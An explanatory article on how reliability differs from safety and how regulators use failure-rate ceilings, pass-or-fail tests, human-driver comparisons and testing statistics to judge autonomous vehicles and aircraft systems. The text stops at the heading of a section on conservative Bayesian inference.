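# Reliability as a measure of safety in the regulation of autonomous systems

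## How does reliability differ from safety?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts for long periods without a person directing each action. Examples include driverless taxis, planetary landers and software agents that work through long tasks on a computer. Regulators deciding whether to approve such a system often judge it by how seldom it fails, how it scores on set tests, or how its accident rate compares with a human's. These all measure reliability or something closely related to it. Safety is a different property, though the two overlap a good deal.

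In a road vehicle, the autonomous system is the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does the whole driving task while it is switched on. That task includes steering, accelerating, slowing and signalling, according to a UN News (2026) report on the United Nations' new regulation for such vehicles. Manufacturers design each ADS to work only within its operational design domain, a set of places, roads, speeds and weather conditions. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary of the UN's draft rules by the law firm Sidley, also lists lighting and the behaviour of other traffic among the conditions a manufacturer must describe. For example, a robotaxi's domain might be the surface streets of a single city, at speeds below 45 miles an hour and without snow.

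### Failure and reliability

A failure occurs when a part or system stops doing what its specification requires. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. By this definition, the brakes did not fail. They worked as well as their designers had promised, but avoiding the crash required more stopping power than that.

Reliability is the probability that a part or system does what its specification requires, for a given time and under given conditions. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour, mile or use. If the failure rate is a constant, λ, then the reliability over a time t is

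R(t) = exp(−λt)

*Exponential*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), works through this calculation for λ = 0.01 failures per hour. Over 100 hours, λt equals 1, so R is exp(−1), or about 0.37, and roughly 63 of every 100 such parts will have failed. The mean time to failure, 1/λ, is also 100 hours, so most parts fail before reaching the average life. Half fail within about 69 hours.

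The formula holds only if λ stays constant. NIST recommends it for the long flat stretch of the "bathtub curve", a plot of failure rate against age that starts high while manufacturing defects show up, levels off, and climbs again as parts wear out. On the flat stretch, a part that has already run for a thousand hours has the same chance of surviving the next hundred as a new one. This assumption is reasonable for many electronic components, but less so for an ADS whose maker keeps changing the software and moving into new cities, because each change can alter both the failure rate and the "given conditions" under which it was measured.

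### Hazard, risk and safety

Safety terms such as hazard and risk are defined by their relation to harm. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some surrounding conditions. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) defines it more strictly, as a state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. A car closing at speed on a pedestrian it has not detected is in a hazardous state, even if no part of the car is broken and the pedestrian happens to step back onto the kerb. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a frequent scrape and a very rare fatal crash may both deserve attention.

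Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, judged for a whole system in its surroundings. *Engineering a Safer World* defines it more strictly, as the absence of accidents. Most standards require only the absence of "unreasonable" risk, presumably because no one knows how to build a car that will never hurt anyone. Under these standards, someone has to decide how much risk is reasonable.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a prominent critic of equating reliability with safety, uses the example of a gun to show that safety depends on surroundings. Firing a reliable gun away from oneself in a large deserted area is safe because nobody is in range. Firing the same gun in a crowded shopping mall is likely to kill people, although the gun is just as reliable there. An engineer could measure that reliability on a test bench without knowing where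 the gun would be fired. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) similarly observe in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that inspecting a single valve can reveal how reliable it is, but not whether the plant around it is acceptably safe.

A system can be reliable without being safe, or safe without being reliable. A lift that always stops level with the floor, and whose doors open only there, is both. A chemical plant that makes its product on schedule for years while leaking toxic material into the neighbourhood is reliable but unsafe. A railway signal that turns red whenever its circuit breaks can be unreliable but safe, because its failures stop the trains, even if they delay a great many of them. The US Air Force's Atlas F missile was neither reliable nor safe. It seldom launched successfully, and according to Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety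 Engineering*, four of the fleet of 71 blew up in their silos within 18 months of entering service.

The same scheme applies to people, though less neatly. An operator who ignores a written procedure is unreliable in the engineering sense, but sometimes prevents an accident by doing so. Dulac and colleagues contrast such cases with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the operators followed training that was wrong for the situation. They add that managers tend to praise operators for breaking procedure when things turn out well and punish them as "unreliable" when things turn out badly.

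Increasing reliability sometimes reduces safety, and vice versa. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure, so the damage can be worse. Designers also have to choose between having a system go into a safe state and having it continue its job. A nuclear plant can usually shut down, but an aircraft in flight cannot. A driverless car is in between, since stopping is safe in a parking bay but much less safe in front of a fire engine.

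### Why the specification matters

Engineers count failures against a specification, so a system can be reliable and still unsafe if the specification is bad. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, mention a driving automation system programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour, in violation of traffic law. The US road safety regulator treated this as a safety defect, and a recall followed. But a car that rolled through a junction at 5 miles an hour was meeting its specification, so a failure rate measured against that specification would not have included the incident.

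One reply is to put safety into the specification. If "do not injure anyone" and "obey traffic law" are requirements, then breaking them is a failure, and the whole system's reliability becomes the same thing as its safety. *Engineering a Safer World* resists this by separating requirements, which come from the system's mission, from constraints on how it may pursue that mission. The chemical plant, for example, has the mission of making chemicals under the constraint of not poisoning the neighbours. The distinction is useful but does not quite answer the reply, because an engineer could write the constraints down and count violations of them too. A better answer is that, in practice, programmers cannot implement "do not injure anyone", and testers cannot check it, until somebody translates it into behaviour for particular situations, and nobody has a complete list of the situations that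 arise on public roads. Koopman and Widen suspect that the list has a heavy tail of very many hazards, each so rare that developers are unlikely to meet it before the cars go into service.

Some reliability engineers think Leveson's point is true but overstated. In Accendo Reliability's *Is There Really a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety*, a practitioner with more than 35 years in the field concedes that an operation can be reliable and unsafe, or safe and unreliable, but insists from experience that a reliable operation is inherently safer than an unreliable one. This is surely right where most accidents begin with something breaking. Leveson herself says the approach has succeeded in commercial aviation, where engineers trace each hazard to the aircraft's components, give every component a reliability target, and fix problems revealed by past accidents. She attributes the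 success largely to designs that change slowly, and reports that accident rates rose on aircraft with new technology such as computerised flight controls. Much of the disagreement is therefore about an empirical question, what share of a given system's accidents starts with a failure. There is less reason to expect a high share for a new kind of machine that runs mostly on software, and accidents can happen with every part working as specified.

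### Two engineering traditions

People have confused reliability with safety for about as long as "reliability" has been a technical term. *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994) traces the technical use to the years just after the First World War, when engineers compared aeroplanes with one, two and four engines and measured their reliability as accidents per hour of flight. The theory came later, from work on machines with many parts. After Germany's first ten V-1 missiles had all exploded on the launch pad or come down too soon, Robert Lusser, called in as a consultant, worked out that if a system needs every part to function, its reliability is the product of the reliabilities of its parts, assuming they fail independently. A system with a hundred parts that are each 99% reliable therefore works only about 37% of the time.

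Electronic equipment on wartime bombers gave no more than 20 hours of trouble-free operation, according to the *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1*. Saleh and Marais (2006), in *Highlights from the early (and pre-) history of reliability engineering*, date the start of the discipline to a 1957 report by AGREE, a US military advisory group on electronic equipment. By then it already had one of its main tools, failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each component can fail and trace how each failure would affect the rest of the system. In the version described in IEEE's *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, they then score each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. That page cites a 1949 US military document as the first formal account, though Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years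 of FMEAs*, warns that published histories disagree about both the date and the inventor. Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction, starting with an unwanted event, such as an accidental launch, and working down through "and" and "or" gates to the combinations of events that could cause it. Bell Laboratories devised it in 1962 for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile, according to IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis*.

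System safety engineering came out of the same missile programmes. The Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966, and pilots got most of the blame. Missiles had no pilots, so their explosions needed another explanation. In one case that Leveson takes from an Air Force manual, the designers of a silo's lift had chosen counterweights only for raising a fuelled missile to the surface to fire it. They hadn't considered that in peacetime the fuelled missile would have to come back down. On the first attempt to lower one, the drive mechanism held until the last five feet, and then the missile dropped and destroyed the silo. Investigators traced many of the early accidents to design, operations and management, and the repairs would have cost so much that the Air Force retired the whole weapon and sped up work on its replacement, Minuteman. The Air Force published its first system safety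 specification in 1962, and a standard for the whole US military, MIL-STD-882, followed in 1969.

Reliability engineering and safety engineering have much in common, and safety engineers adopted the fault tree at once. But a reliability engineer typically starts from the components and asks how each might fail, while a system safety engineer starts from the hazards and asks how the whole system, including its operators and surroundings, could reach a hazardous state, with or without a failure. The safety analysis has to start early because, by the estimate Leveson cites, engineers make 70% to 90% of safety-related design decisions in the early phases of a project.

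### Safety without a driver

Automotive safety standards borrow a good deal from reliability engineering. ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by *malfunctioning* behaviour. Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, point out that this assumes a vehicle will be safe if it carries out its design intent perfectly. A later standard, ISO 21448, fills part of this gap by covering functional insufficiencies, cases in which nothing is broken but the design or specification is inadequate for a situation, such as a camera that cannot see far enough in fog. But both standards were developed around vehicles with a human on board, who contributed a lot to safety. Drivers notice when conditions have become too bad to continue, make room for ambulances, and know that yellow tape across a street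 means they should not drive through.

With the driver gone, Koopman and Widen argue, the definition of safety has to take in those duties. Their main changes look like this:

| Term | In ISO 26262 | As Koopman and Widen propose |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as damage | Physical injury to people | Any adverse outcome, including damage to property, animals, the environment or society at large |
| Risk | Probability of harm, combined with its severity | Probability of a loss or a *pattern* of losses, combined with how much it matters to those affected |
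| Acceptable safety | No unreasonable risk | The system meets every safety constraint, and a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) shows it |

A safety constraint is any limit that stakeholders place on risk or on other aspects of the system. Keeping total risk low would normally be one constraint among several. A hypothetical from the same paper shows why others are needed. In it, automated cars halve total road deaths but double pedestrian deaths. Many people would refuse to call these cars safe despite the lower total, and under the proposed definitions a limit on pedestrian deaths could rule them out. Koopman and Widen also remove the phrase "in a given environment" from the usual definition of a safety case, because a driverless car has to recognise for itself that it has left its operational design domain and then respond sensibly.

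The proposal would be harder for a regulator to apply. One risk figure can be compared with one limit, but a set of constraints doesn't naturally add up to a single figure, and somebody has to decide whose constraints count. Constraints can also conflict, even in a much simpler machine such as an automatic train door, which must never open away from a platform but must open anywhere in an emergency. Koopman and Widen offer their wording as the start of a discussion, but they reject the easier option of keeping the old definitions and interpreting them more broadly. They argue that companies working to a standard have every incentive to choose whichever interpretation costs them least.

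## Where do safety rules rely on reliability?

Few regulators work with a full set of safety constraints of the kind Koopman and Widen propose. Aviation authorities limit the probability that equipment fails dangerously. American car regulators write pass-or-fail tests for vehicles. Regulators of driverless vehicles, especially in Europe, also consider whether the vehicle is more dangerous than one with a human driver. None of these regulators relies on a number alone, and aviation authorities rely on theirs less than people often suppose.

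### Ceilings for aircraft

Nearly all equipment on a large passenger aircraft certified in the United States, including the coffee makers, has to satisfy 14 CFR 25.1309. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces this regulation, and its current text comes from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024). The regulation sets requirements for "failure conditions", which are the effects of one or more failures or errors on the aircraft and the people in or near it. A catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable" and "must not result from a single failure". A hazardous one must be "extremely remote", and a major one "remote".

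The regulation defines those phrases in words. An extremely improbable condition, for example, is one that nobody expects to occur during the operating life of all aircraft of the type. The numbers come from separate guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). Manufacturers may follow this guidance or use another method that satisfies the agency.

| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed likelihood | Average probability per flight hour |
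|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margin, possible injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margin, a few people seriously hurt or killed | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

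One event in a billion flight hours is one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. No test programme could run that long, so engineers calculate the figure from the failure rates of components, often with a fault tree.

The limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours dates back to Concorde. British regulators in the 1960s estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that roughly a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems, so they wanted systems to cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard to check this total was impractical. The regulators instead assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The FAA still uses the same values.

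A ceiling on each condition limits the total only if the guess of a hundred conditions is about right. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would fly 90 million hours. Over that time, a catastrophic condition exactly at the ceiling would occur 0.09 times on average, so probably never. A hundred such conditions would together cause about nine accidents. Most conditions on a real aircraft are presumably well below the ceiling, but the example shows why the FAA warns that its figures are not accident-rate goals.

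The agency limits the role of calculated probabilities in other ways. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the condition can occur. Engineers must also show that the aircraft would survive the failure of any single component on any flight, however reliable that component is. Because component failure data are rough, the guidance allows the calculated probability of a catastrophic condition to be up to three times the ceiling.

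The FAA's safety assessments do not assign probabilities to mistakes. Under the agency's definitions, an error in a requirement, design or program may cause a failure but is not itself a failure. Manufacturers deal with such errors through "development assurance", a planned process of checking requirements, designs and code that is more rigorous when the possible consequences are worse. The agency also considers it infeasible to calculate how often pilots and mechanics will make mistakes. If a design depends on the crew's response, the manufacturer must show that pilots will recognise the warning and can reasonably be expected to act in time. After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress told the agency to have manufacturers document their assumptions about response times more clearly.

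### When failures share a cause

The calculation behind a figure like 10⁻⁹ usually depends on redundancy, and redundancy depends on independence. Suppose an aircraft has two flight computers, either of which can fly it alone, and each fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the probability that both computers fail in the same hour is

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

or one in 10 billion. This is ten times better than the ceiling for a catastrophic condition.

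Now suppose that 1% of the failures have a cause that disables both computers, such as a power fault or a leak in the bay where they sit. Engineers call these common-cause failures, and a standard way to model them is to let β stand for their share of all failures. The probability of losing both computers in the same hour is then about

((1 − β) × 10⁻⁵)² + β × 10⁻⁵

With β = 0.01, the first term is still about 10⁻¹⁰, but the second is 10⁻⁷. The total is about one in 10 million, which is a thousand times the earlier total and a hundred times the ceiling.

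Common causes limit how much better computers help. If each computer failed only once in a million hours, the figure for independent failures would improve a hundredfold, but the figure that includes common causes would improve only tenfold, to 10⁻⁸. To get the original pair under 10⁻⁹, the designers would have to keep common causes to fewer than about one failure in 11,000. Confirming that from experience would require observing many thousands of failures, and 11,000 failures at the original computers' failure rate would take over a billion hours of running.

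Aviation rules deal with this problem mostly by engineering judgement. The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent. The two computers that could fail from a common cause would therefore break the rule against single failures, whatever the probability of both failing. The guidance lists many possible common causes, including leaking fluids, fires, sensors that feed several systems, and errors in specification or maintenance. It also describes three studies of independence, in which engineers examine what is installed next to what, consider outside events such as bird strikes and burst tyres, and look for errors that could affect every copy of a part.

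Independence is especially hard to achieve with software. Two computers running the same program will usually make the same mistake when they receive the same input, so β is close to 1 for programming errors. Sensors can also degrade together without breaking. A driverless car may carry cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and thick fog can degrade both at once. Because the two kinds of sensor break for different reasons, an analysis that counted only failures would treat them as independent.

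### Ceilings for cars

ISO 26262 sets a similar limit on failures in the electronics of road vehicles, although it is an industry standard that companies in the United States follow voluntarily. Engineers grade each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how easily the driver or other people could avoid the harm. The worst combination gets the grade Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) D. At that grade, random hardware failures should defeat the relevant safety goal less than once in 100 million hours (10⁻⁸ per hour). For ASIL C, the target is 10⁻⁷ per hour. At ASIL D, the standard also requires that faults accounting for at least 99% of the relevant hardware's failure rate be either harmless on their own or covered by a safety mechanism.

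An hourly target can look stricter than it is when many vehicles are on the road. Americans drive about 100 billion hours a year, so if dangerous hardware faults occurred in every car at exactly the ASIL D limit, there would be roughly a thousand a year. Under the standard, the targets are mainly for comparing a new design with existing ones, not for predicting how often faults will occur.

The targets cover only random hardware failures. As in aviation, the requirements for software govern how engineers develop it and don't set a failure rate. The grading also assumes that a driver may be able to avoid the harm. For a car without a driver, an analyst would normally have to treat many hazards as uncontrollable. This raises the grade and tightens the hardware targets, but more dependable hardware doesn't replace the driver's judgement.

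*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires manufacturers seeking EU approval for a fully automated vehicle to set acceptance criteria for the risk that remains in its automated driving system. A footnote gives "an indicative aggregated acceptance criteria of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation", which "could be considered" when such systems enter the market. The figure is a suggestion rather than a legal limit, and manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leaves no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation but left the footnote unchanged.

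At an average of 30 miles an hour, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is one death per 300 million miles. American roads see about one death per 80 million miles, so the figure is demanding by American standards, though less so by those of the EU, where roads are safer. Unlike the ceilings for aircraft and car electronics, it counts deaths whatever their cause, including those that occur when every part works as designed. The Commission separately requires "operational safety", which covers hazards that arise without any fault, such as a missed detection or a camera blinded by low sun. The fatality rate is hard to estimate before launch, when a manufacturer is unlikely to have driven anything like 300 million miles.

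### Tests that a vehicle passes or fails

In the United States, car manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. Unlike aircraft regulators, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve a new model before it goes on sale. NHTSA then buys and tests some vehicles, investigates complaints, and can order a recall if a vehicle breaks a standard or has a safety defect.

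This arrangement depends on standards that both sides can check in the same way. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that, by law, each standard must meet a safety need, be practicable, and be "stated in objective terms". Courts have enforced these requirements. In 1972, in a case brought by Chrysler and other carmakers, a federal appeals court sent back part of a rule on airbags and similar restraints because NHTSA had not specified the crash-test dummy precisely enough. Two dummies that met the specification could behave differently, so the same car might pass with one and fail with the other. The judges held that an objective test has to give the same result under the same conditions, as measured by instruments. In 1978 another appeals court suspended parts of a truck braking standard, partly because NHTSA lacked good evidence that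 the antilock systems it effectively required were reliable in service.

The federal brake standard for cars requires, among other things, that a car stop from 100 kilometres an hour within 70 metres. Passing the test shows that a car has good brakes, but not that the driver will use them in time. Congress and NHTSA left that to state driver licensing. A driverless car that has conventional controls and meets all existing standards can therefore go on sale without passing any federal test of how it drives.

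NHTSA has been trying to fill this gap for years. Its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) asked for comments on a framework to "objectively define, assess, and manage" the safety of ADS performance. On 10 March 2026, the agency announced that it was starting a rulemaking on ADS performance, which it expects to produce one or more safety standards. According to Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the government's July 2026 agenda says NHTSA expects to identify "behavioral competencies" and assess them with tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". It also plans measures to predict and track the safety outcomes linked to each competency. A competency might be giving way to a pedestrian at a crossing, or merging into fast traffic.

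When that agenda was published, the work was at the pre-rule stage, so NHTSA had not yet proposed any requirements. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, told an interviewer that officials hope to finish before the end of President Trump's current term, Transport Topics reported. The target year is 2028, according to AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA plans new autonomous vehicle safety requirements by 2028*. Sidley's lawyers doubt that the standards will be ready in time. Most of NHTSA's other current rulemakings on driverless vehicles adapt old requirements that assume a driver, such as those for windscreen wipers and sun visors, and do not address driving ability.

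The legal demand for objectivity will make the driving tests hard to write. If NHTSA publishes exact scenarios, manufacturers can tune their software to pass them, and a pass will be weak evidence of how the car handles other situations. If NHTSA varies the scenarios unpredictably, a pass will be better evidence, but the same car may pass one day and fail the next. NHTSA notes that test procedures must also let a manufacturer ensure in advance that its vehicle complies. As a compromise, the agency could publish a range of scenarios, test the car on many drawn at random from it, and set a required pass rate. The test would then measure reliability statistically, and the car's pass rate would depend heavily on which scenarios the agency included in the range.

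Europe already has driving tests of this kind for one narrow task. The Commission's 2026 amendment adds test scenarios for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself through a car park at no more than 30 kilometres an hour. Testers place an object in the car's path behind a curve, on a ramp and in a parking space, and the car must stop for it. In other tests, something crosses in front of the moving car or another vehicle claims the right of way. The approval authority sets the pass criteria and can ask for more scenarios.

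The choice of test object is a little worrying. The amendment defines the "smallest relevant object" as the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking system is able to detect and react to, as specified by the manufacturer. A system that could not detect a crawling toddler might therefore be tested with a larger child-sized dummy and pass. An alert approval authority could refuse to accept this, since the wider regulation still requires the vehicle to be free of unreasonable risk, but the safeguard would then be the authority's judgement rather than the test.

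### Comparisons with human drivers

Comparing a driverless vehicle with a human driver seems to avoid the problem of choosing an acceptable level of risk, because society already tolerates the risk from human driving. The Commission defines "unreasonable risk" as an overall level of risk that is "increased compared to a manually driven vehicle" in similar services and situations. American law has a related test for vehicles that do not meet every federal standard. One ground for an exemption is that the vehicle has an "overall safety level" at least equal to that of nonexempt vehicles. NHTSA must also find that the exemption would be in the public interest.

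These comparisons leave several choices open, including which human drivers to compare against. Ordinary accident statistics include drunk, tired and speeding drivers. Elsewhere in the same regulation, the Commission tells manufacturers to take account of "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles", and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar benchmark of "careful and competent human drivers". If careful drivers crashed half as often as average ones, an ADS that crashed 20% less than average would pass a comparison with average drivers but fail one with careful drivers.

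The word "overall" also matters, because Koopman and Widen's hypothetical cars, which halved total deaths but doubled pedestrian deaths, could pass a test of overall risk. The drop in occupant deaths would be larger than the rise in pedestrian deaths.

The comparison can also go out of date. NHTSA found that fixed conditions suited exempted ADS vehicles badly because the vehicles' capabilities and operating areas keep changing. Since June 2025, it has used an approach that lets it attach separate operating permissions to an exemption and revise them later. A company might start with slow vehicles in a small area and ask to expand. This is sensible, although the agency has to repeat much of its assessment each time a permission changes.

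A comparison also requires data on how often the vehicles crash. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes under its Standing General Order. Between June and the end of 2025, it received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver-assistance systems that a human must supervise. The reports do not include the whole fleet's mileage, so they do not provide a crash rate on their own. The agency uses them mainly to find problems, and its discussions with companies contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026.

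From 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles required companies testing autonomous cars to report their miles and "disengagements" each year. A disengagement occurred when the technology failed and handed over control, or when the test driver had to take over for safety. Journalists and investors used these reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement.

The ranking was misleading. A company that tested on quiet suburban roads looked better than one that tested in central San Francisco. A cautious test driver who took over early made the software look worse, although a regulator should want test drivers to be cautious. Companies also disagreed about which takeovers the rule covered. The figure couldn't be used to compare the car with a human driver either, since a person driving alone never disengages. In April 2025 the department set out to replace the annual disengagement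 reports with more frequent data on events such as system failures, hard braking and vehicles stuck in the road. These categories are still imperfect, but they cover actual events rather than a test driver's fears about what might happen.

### Safety by numbers and safety by design

Numerical rules have several advantages over expert opinion. A regulator can use them to compare two manufacturers on the same scale, or one manufacturer over time. A company can find out before launch whether it complies, and an official can enforce a limit without first winning an argument about engineering philosophy. Numerical rules also hold up better in court. After the 1972 ruling, a federal standard that only required cars to drive prudently would probably not survive a challenge. Aviation has also used its figures for decades. The FAA reports that the resulting safety in service has remained acceptable,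 though it credits the figures together with fail-safe design and qualitative judgement.

People who develop driverless cars disagree about how far mileage and crash figures can establish safety. Some, often with a background in machine learning, see safety mainly as a matter of performance. They consider the cars safe if they crash less than people do, and expect more miles to prove it. When Google began its driverless car project in 2009, it set its engineers a target of about 100,000 miles on public roads, along with ten difficult routes. In 2020 Tesla advertised 3 billion miles on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that still needed a human to supervise it, so the miles were partly evidence of how well people supervised the system.

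Engineers who have worked on aircraft or other safety-critical machines tend to assume that a heavy object moving quickly among people will eventually kill someone, and they start by asking how. They want to know what an autonomous car does when a sensor drops out, whether the backup would fail for the same reason, and how the car detects that it has left the conditions it was designed for. They welcome a good record, but it does not answer these questions.

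Safety engineers and machine-learning engineers disagree most sharply about neural networks, whose decisions even their designers often cannot explain. Safety engineers want to know why a car braked, because otherwise it is hard to tell whether it will brake in situations that were not tested. Machine-learning engineers reply that doctors give vaccines based on trial statistics, without fully understanding how they work. This is a fair answer to demands for a complete explanation, but an ADS, unlike a vaccine, changes after its trial, so last year's crash rate partly reflects an earlier version. Trial participants should also resemble the eventual patients, and miles driven in sunny Phoenix are poor evidence of how an ADS will perform in a Boston winter.

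Evidence about design is also limited, because engineers can only check for hazards they have thought of. Road statistics can reveal others if the cars have driven far enough to encounter them.

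## How much testing would show that a system is safe?

The amount of testing needed depends on how rare the harm is and how confident the regulator wants to be. The calculation is simplest when nothing goes wrong during the test.

### A test without failures

Suppose that a fleet has deaths at a constant rate of r per mile. The probability that it drives n miles without one is exp(−rn), the same formula as for the reliability of an electronic part. Let r be the highest rate the regulator would accept. A clean record is good evidence only if a fleet at that rate would have been unlikely to achieve it, so for a confidence level C the tester needs

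exp(−rn) = 1 − C

and therefore

n = −ln(1 − C) / r

In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), where 3 approximates −ln(0.05)). The distance rises to 422 million miles at 99% confidence and falls to 64 million at 50%, a level that carmakers sometimes use for components. To show with 95% confidence that it meets the European Commission's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, a fleet would have to drive 30 million hours without a death, or 900 million miles at 30 miles an hour.

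The 95% means that a fleet worse than the benchmark would have had less than a 5% chance of a record this clean. It is not the probability that the fleet is as safe as human drivers.

Safe fleets would also often fail the test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would complete 275 million miles without a death only 5% of the time, and a fleet twice as safe would do so 22% of the time. Even a fleet ten times as safe would fail about one attempt in four. After one death, the same claim could still be supported, but only with 435 million miles in total and no second death.

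### The miles needed to beat human drivers

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, made the figure of 275 million miles well known. At the time, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have needed 12.5 years to reach 275 million.

A clean record is the most favourable case, and it shows only that the fleet is not worse than people. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance needed to estimate a fleet's rate to within 20%, and the distance needed to show that it is 20% better than the human rate:

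| Aim of the test | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than this, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate of this size to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% lower than this | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

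The distances in the bottom row come from the formula

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − λ))²

where h is the human rate and λ is the fleet's. The constant 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Without that second requirement 5 billion miles would do, but a fleet that really was 20% safer would then have only an even chance of proving it. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates, small improvements are extremely expensive to demonstrate. An improvement of 5% in the death rate would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for the fleet of 100 cars.

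These distances also depend on the human death rate, which changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. At the rate used in the previous section, one death per 80 million miles, the failure-free test shrinks to 240 million miles. The human rate is quite uncertain for lesser harms. Allowing for unreported crashes raises the human crash rate from 190 to an estimated 382 per 100 million miles, so whether a fleet passes could depend on which figure is used.

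The RAND report's estimates of testing time have held up less well than its estimates of mileage. In December 2025, on a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones called its figure of 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles "just silly", because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a car is safe enough to be *allowed* into mass use. A fleet of 100,000 cars can produce the evidence, but only by exposing the public to a risk that is still unknown. Aviation authorities have the same difficulty when they certify an airliner. They know that most types have turned out well, but they have to judge whether this particular type will.

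### The older limit on software

Engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, so a tester running a single copy would wait, on average, more than a million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

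Software fails when it receives an input that its programmers mishandled, rather than from wear, and its failures look random because the inputs are. Fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improving trend might therefore require less testing. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data from six programs. For one program, the trend implied that the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. Later faults take longer to find because those that cause frequent failures tend to be removed first.

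Another method is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If the versions failed independently, each would need only modest reliability, which testers could measure. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson with 27 versions and a million test inputs, versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Testing can't establish independence either, because joint failures can be too rare to observe. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a tester who ran them for a century would probably never see a joint failure.

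The limit applies to systems that handle a constant stream of inputs, as driving software clearly does. But a system that acts only once a day could reach the same standard in about 16 months if testers can run it ten times a second.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar limit using Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a degree of belief and updates it on the evidence. If the assessor has no useful prior knowledge and sees the system run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t is

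t₀ / (t₀ + t)

For t = t₀ this is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore give an even chance of another thousand, and very little assurance about the next million. An assessor who can test for only a thousand hours, and who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, essentially has to believe before the test begins that the system will run that long.

A good development process can justify some prior belief that a system is reliable, but not that much. If a company's method has produced ten sufficiently reliable systems in ten attempts, a similar calculation still gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next one will miss its target. Both 1993 papers concern extremely low failure rates, and their conclusions don't rule out using testing to establish moderate ones.

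### Conservative Bayesian inference

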